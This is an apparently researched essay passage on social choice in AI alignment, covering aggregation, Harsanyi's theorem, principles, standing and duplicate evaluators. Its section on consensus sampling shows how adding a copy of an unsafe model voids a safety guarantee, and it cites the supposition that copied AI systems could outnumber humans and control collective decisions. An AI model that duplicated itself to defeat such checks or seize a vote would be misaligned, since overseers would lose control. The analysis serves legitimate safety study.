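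| The Habermas Machine's vote | Build the road |
| Generative social choice with two statements | One statement for each side |
| Blair and Larson's search for one statement | The vague statement, if its value follows the ratings |

The Habermas Machine picks the majority's option because three of the five people rank building first, and the Schulze method selects an option that beats each of the others by majority. The critique round might add the other two people's objections to the text, but the same majority could still decide between the drafts. Averaging the ratings avoids that result only by selecting a statement that leaves the question open.

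The lottery's odds depend on how much people value the vague statement. Suppose each side's own statement is worth 1 to its supporters and 0 to everyone else. If the vague statement is worth less than 0.5 to everyone, the lottery gives building a 60% chance and not building a 40% chance. If it is worth more than 0.6 to everyone, the lottery always chooses the vague statement. In the first case, the two opponents have a 40% chance of getting their way, but the road is still either built or not built.

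The first two systems therefore still use a vote, but it takes place inside the system, and a model supplies most of the ballots. A slate and a lottery assign shares instead of picking a single winner, though each still needs a formula to set the shares. Community Notes requires support from both camps instead of a majority, and it is the only one of these methods that can return no answer. If one camp rejects an accurate correction, the false post stays up without the correction.

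## Does someone still have to make a collective choice?

Community Notes leaves a post uncorrected when the two camps disagree because its designers chose that outcome. Supporters of aggregation (merging many preferences into one result) argue that every method that keeps preferences separate relies on a similar choice. They point out that a group often has to act on a single policy, and if its members' preferences don't determine which one, something else will, such as the design of the method.

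### How the choice moves elsewhere

Suppose again that three of five residents want a road and two don't. If the council publishes all five views, whoever reads the report makes the decision. If it requires unanimity for any change, there will be no road, because there isn't one now. If it lets a resident drawn by lot decide, the road has a 60% chance. Consensus sampling would give considerable power to whoever assembled the panel of models and set the quorum. Whichever method the council uses, all five residents will have to live with the result.

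People who disagree about an AI system can sometimes build two, which Conitzer and colleagues compare to friends splitting up when they can't agree on a restaurant. But a national government may want one system for all its citizens, and adopting two could amount to splitting the country. Separate systems may also have to interact and could come into conflict if their goals differ.

They expect deliberate aggregation to produce fairer systems that more people accept, and more accurate answers to factual questions. Developers who pool annotators' comparisons already merge preferences, but the voting rule is hidden in the training method. One of their proposals has several people rank the same responses, combines the rankings by a stated rule, and trains the reward model on the result. Outsiders could then see and criticise the rule.

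Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat the whole AI system as a social choice function:

*f*(X, P<sub>1</sub>, …, P<sub>*n*</sub>) = Y

X is the prompt, each P is what one stakeholder wants, and Y is the output. In Bachmann and colleagues' example, a chatbot advises school students on university courses. Parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and eight institutions each want it to reflect their own agenda. When a student who likes video games asks what to study, the chatbot might list three computer science degrees. That answer favours some institutions over others, whether or not anyone asked the institutions what they wanted. Many current systems take no stakeholder input, which the researchers suggest may be "an even more extreme form of dictatorship" than always following one voter.

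Testers could use the model to check a system against the conditions that theorists apply to voting rules. They could count how often a stakeholder gets a worse answer by stating a preference than by staying silent. They could also compare the system's answers with and without stakeholders' input. If everyone prefers the answer produced without their input, something has gone wrong. Bachmann and colleagues have not yet run these tests on a real system.

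Their definition includes several of the alternatives to voting. A chatbot that prints every stakeholder's recommendation, or follows one stakeholder chosen at random, also turns preferences into an output. The model therefore supports the claim that somebody must choose a procedure, but not the stronger claim that the procedure must trade off one person's preferences against another's.

### Harsanyi's theorem

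In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for the stronger claim. He considered choices between gambles whose probabilities everyone accepts and made three assumptions.

- **Rational individuals.** We can give each person's outcomes numerical values so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average value.
- **A rational group.** We can do the same for the group.
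- **Pareto indifference.** If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

It follows that the group's value for any gamble is a weighted sum of its members' values, plus a constant. Two people are enough to show why. By Pareto indifference, the group's value can depend only on what a gamble is worth to Anna and what it is worth to Ben, so we can write it as *W*(*a*, *b*). Now toss a fair coin between two outcomes. The toss is worth the average of the two outcomes to Anna, to Ben and, because the group is rational in the same sense, to the group as well. So *W* applied to the averages must equal the average of the two values of *W*, and the same is true for any other odds. The only functions that behave this way have the form:

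*W* = *w*<sub>A</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>B</sub>*b* + *c*

If the group also prefers any change that benefits somebody and harms nobody, both weights are positive. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because choices between gambles provide more information than rankings.

Earlier, Anna and Ben each valued their own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 9. If both have a weight of 1, the compromise scores 18 and each favourite scores 10, so the group chooses the compromise, which a random draw can never select. But Harsanyi's assumptions don't fix the weights. If Anna's weight is more than nine times Ben's, the group chooses her favourite and still satisfies every assumption. Choosing fair weights requires the comparisons between people's feelings that Arrow rejected.

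The assumption that a group is rational is also open to dispute. Suppose there is no compromise option. Giving Anna her favourite is worth 10 to her and 0 to Ben, while a coin toss between their favourites is worth 5 to each. A group that adds up values has no reason to prefer the toss, though many people would find it fairer. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967. One reply is that a group with Diamond's preference can't act on it consistently. Once Anna wins the toss, the group again faces an outcome worth 10 to her and 0 to Ben, so it seems to have the same reason to toss again. Diamond's supporters can answer that Ben has already had his chance. Anyone who defends the random draw because it is fair, and not just because it prevents lying, has to side with Diamond.

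The theorem also applies only to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. When people disagree about the odds, as Anna and Ben did about the referendum, similar assumptions lead to Hylland and Zeckhauser's impossibility result.

### Principles instead of sums

Gabriel objects to the preferences that go into such a sum. People sometimes want things that harm them, or want to hurt other people or control other people's private lives. People with few opportunities may have learned to want very little. An AI system that adds up these preferences will act on all of them. A sum can also ignore what we owe to individuals, including respect for their rights. Gabriel points out that scapegoating an innocent person could be wrong even if it would prevent violence and serve society's collective interest.

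Gabriel would look for principles that people with different values can accept, each for their own reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Human rights are his main example, since some people support them because they consider life sacred and others because they see them as part of a contract between citizen and state. Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. He thinks people in that position would probably want AI to be safe and would forbid actions that benefit nobody. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

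*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts reward models for limited tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they already weigh cost against quality or comfort, so a single score is a reasonable summary of what they want. But a score learned from judgements of how well a response follows instructions is a poor guide to anything else. For more general systems, the paper proposes standards suited to the system's role, such as the standards for a good assistant. People can often agree on what a role requires without sharing values. Patients of different religions, for instance, can all want their doctor to keep their records private.

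Gabriel and Geoff Keeling later described alignment as the fair treatment of claims. In their view, people affected by an AI system are owed a justification for how it operates, and its principles should come from a fair process. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) takes a related position, contractualism, which judges a rule by whether the people it affects would agree to it. This test is meant to stop one party from imposing its views on the others. According to the paper, we can seldom work out what people would agree to under ideal conditions, so it suggests that AI systems use approximations that need fewer resources.

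### Whether principles avoid aggregation

Supporters of aggregation can reply that broad principles hide disagreement. Gabriel himself cites a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines that found growing agreement on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but wide differences in how the guidelines interpreted them. For example, two people can both endorse fairness when one cares only about unbiased procedures and the other also cares about who gets rich.

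Principles can also conflict. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating principles as voters, each of which ranks the possible responses. Helpfulness may put a detailed answer first while harmlessness puts it last, so the system needs a rule for combining the two rankings. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish "moral aggregation", which combines values, from "social aggregation", which combines different people's views. A developer who gives up social aggregation may still need moral aggregation. Even *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* assumes that agreement aims at mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare, and allows that these may have to be aggregated in some unusual way.

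Hypothetical agreements raise a further problem, because somebody has to work out what people would agree to. Korinek and Balwit discuss a perfectly altruistic operator who builds an AI system to follow society's preferences. If the operator misreads those preferences, or they change, the operator becomes a dictator. A democratic process could correct the mistake. But Gabriel accepts that the paradoxes of social choice may return if people vote on the principles, and the group may then need another vote to decide how to vote.

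Supporters of principles can fairly reply that voting on a general rule is different from adding up preferences in every case the rule covers. People can debate the rule in advance, often before they know whether it will help or hurt them, and a defendant can appeal to it later against a hostile majority. Losing voters may also accept a rule because they accept the vote that produced it, as people do with speed limits they consider too low. Gabriel thinks democratic endorsement can make principles binding in a way that a good argument for them cannot.

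Explicit aggregation leads to the same regress. Bachmann and colleagues say that some stakeholders may deserve more weight than others, and that this should be decided democratically, perhaps by a council advised by experts. But somebody then has to choose the council. Both approaches therefore depend on people accepting a starting procedure that no earlier vote has approved.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Bachmann and colleagues don't want to reduce democracy to adding up preferences, and they expect stakeholders to need discussion before forming an informed view. Gabriel includes voting among the ways to select principles. They still disagree about whether a large enough benefit to the majority can justify serious harm to one person. Adding up preferences always permits this once the benefit is large enough, while a right may rule it out.

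### Who counts, and how anyone finds out what they want

Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who bases an AI system on society's views must first answer three questions.

- **Standing.** Whose views count?
- **Measurement.** How does the designer find out what those views are?
- **Aggregation.** How does the designer combine them?

Baum illustrates standing with a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to travel. They gain from a shorter trip, but the car's pollution also affects people who have no say. A study he cites found that a self-driving car's energy efficiency can vary by 13% depending on its programming. A designer must also decide whether to include children (about a quarter of humanity is under 15), future generations and animals, and who should speak for those who can't speak for themselves.

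The way preferences are measured can change the result even when only one person is measured. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copies her driving will speed, but one that follows her stated views on how people ought to drive will save energy. He also cites a review of 41 attempts to measure how much less people value a gain if it comes later. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing. Differences in method seemed to explain much of that range.

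The last question is hardest when people refuse to make trade-offs. If one person thinks heavy pollution must never be allowed and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive, each view has unlimited strength, so adding them gives no answer. The designer can cap the strength of every view, but this misrepresents what both people believe.

Baum denies that designers can "let the AI figure it out", because whoever sets up a process decides who takes part at the start. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Methods that keep preferences separate may avoid the question of aggregation, but somebody still has to decide who gets a row in the report or a place in the draw, and what to ask them. A designer who builds in a fixed moral theory also has to decide whose welfare the theory counts. Baum therefore thinks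 these choices can matter more than whether to use social choice at all.

Conitzer and colleagues describe several ways to choose evaluators more carefully. Developers could select a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. They could also let the people affected elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. These methods require a list of the people affected, and Bachmann and colleagues leave open who should be on it.

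People may also try to change society's values once they know that an AI system will follow those values. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers extreme forms of this, including fertility policy and genocide, which would change the population whose values are counted. He recommends ethical standards for which kinds of influence are acceptable, and governance to enforce those standards.

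### Duplicate evaluators

Adding evaluators is easier than changing who belongs to a society. Two more evaluators who favor C raise its chance in a random draw from 2/11 to 4/13. If both rank the answers C, A, B, the Borda totals become 14 for A, 13 for B and 12 for C, so the winner changes from B to A, the new evaluators' second choice. C would win under plurality if four such evaluators joined in total, and under Borda if five did.

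Under the unanimity rule, adding evaluators can only reduce the number of pairs that are ranked, though adding an exact copy of an existing evaluator changes nothing. But someone with two accounts can leave every pair unranked by submitting a ranking from one and its reverse from the other. Conitzer and colleagues mention false-name-proofness, the property that nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. They consider it important for online votes but irrelevant to a faculty meeting where everyone can see who is voting.

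A duplicate can do more damage in consensus sampling. In the earlier example, Models 1 and 2 each had a 1% risk of producing the unsafe output, and Model 3 always produced it. Suppose the operator adds a fourth model, assumes that three of the four are safe, and allows five tries.

| Fourth model | Requests answered | Unsafe answers, as a share of requests | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Model 1 | 99% | 1.6% | 5% |
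| Copy of Model 3 | 99% | 56% | None |

The guaranteed limit is five times the average risk of the three safest models. In the second panel, one of those three is Model 3 or its copy, so their average risk is 34%. Five times that is more than 100%, so the guarantee doesn't limit the risk. Both panels answer equally often, so the operator can't tell them apart from the abstention rate. If the operator assumes only two safe models in the second panel, the 5% limit still holds, but the algorithm abstains on 95% of requests and every answer it gives is unsafe.

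The first panel is less reassuring than it looks, too, since the copy would vouch for any hidden defect in Model 1.

One remedy is to give related evaluators less weight. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the usual rule of treating all voters equally may not suit AI training, partly because some evaluators influence others. Reducing their weight is reasonable for questions of fact, where a copied answer adds no evidence, but it is harder to justify for preferences. If ten people want the same thing because they grew up in the same town, each of them still has to live with the result.

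Baum notes that if AI systems ever deserve standing, their owners could copy them until they outnumbered humanity. He thinks excluding them just because they would win the vote would arguably be unjust, but including them could let them control the process.

### When a group needs one answer

Many choices, such as how long a chatbot's answers should be, mainly affect the person who makes them. A system can give each user what they want without merging anyone's preferences. Korinek and Balwit's idea of an externality, an effect on others who haven't agreed to it and aren't compensated, helps identify these cases. Some choices look private but have externalities. When passengers choose a car's speed, for example, they also affect the air other people breathe.

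Advice also leaves the final choice to the user. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a voting rule that selects several winners, so that a chatbot could present, say, three typical answers to a question. Choosing the three still requires a collective decision, but a mistake does little harm if the user can ask for more. The harm is greater if the same party loses each time. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that repeatedly leaves out a university with suitable courses. Individual students may not notice the omission, so somebody has to check the answers over time.

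The case for open aggregation is strongest for rules that bind everyone, such as when a platform may delete a comment or how much bias is acceptable in software that screens job applicants. Publishing a table of opinions doesn't settle which rule the platform should follow, and enforcing a different randomly drawn rule each day would treat similar people differently. When the rule is a number, the group can use the median of its members' preferred values, since nobody gains by exaggerating if preferences are single-peaked. Rights can limit what the majority may decide.

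For rare, severe harms, a veto is more suitable than a sum or a random draw if refusing does little harm. A sum can let small benefits to many people outweigh a disaster for a few, and a random draw will eventually pick someone who would allow the disaster. Under a veto, if Anna accepts a 1% risk and Ben accepts 5%, the system follows Anna. A veto does more harm when refusal is itself dangerous, as when a patient urgently needs to know a safe dose of a drug. Somebody must therefore decide which requests are subject to a veto, and that decision is also a shared rule because it binds every user.
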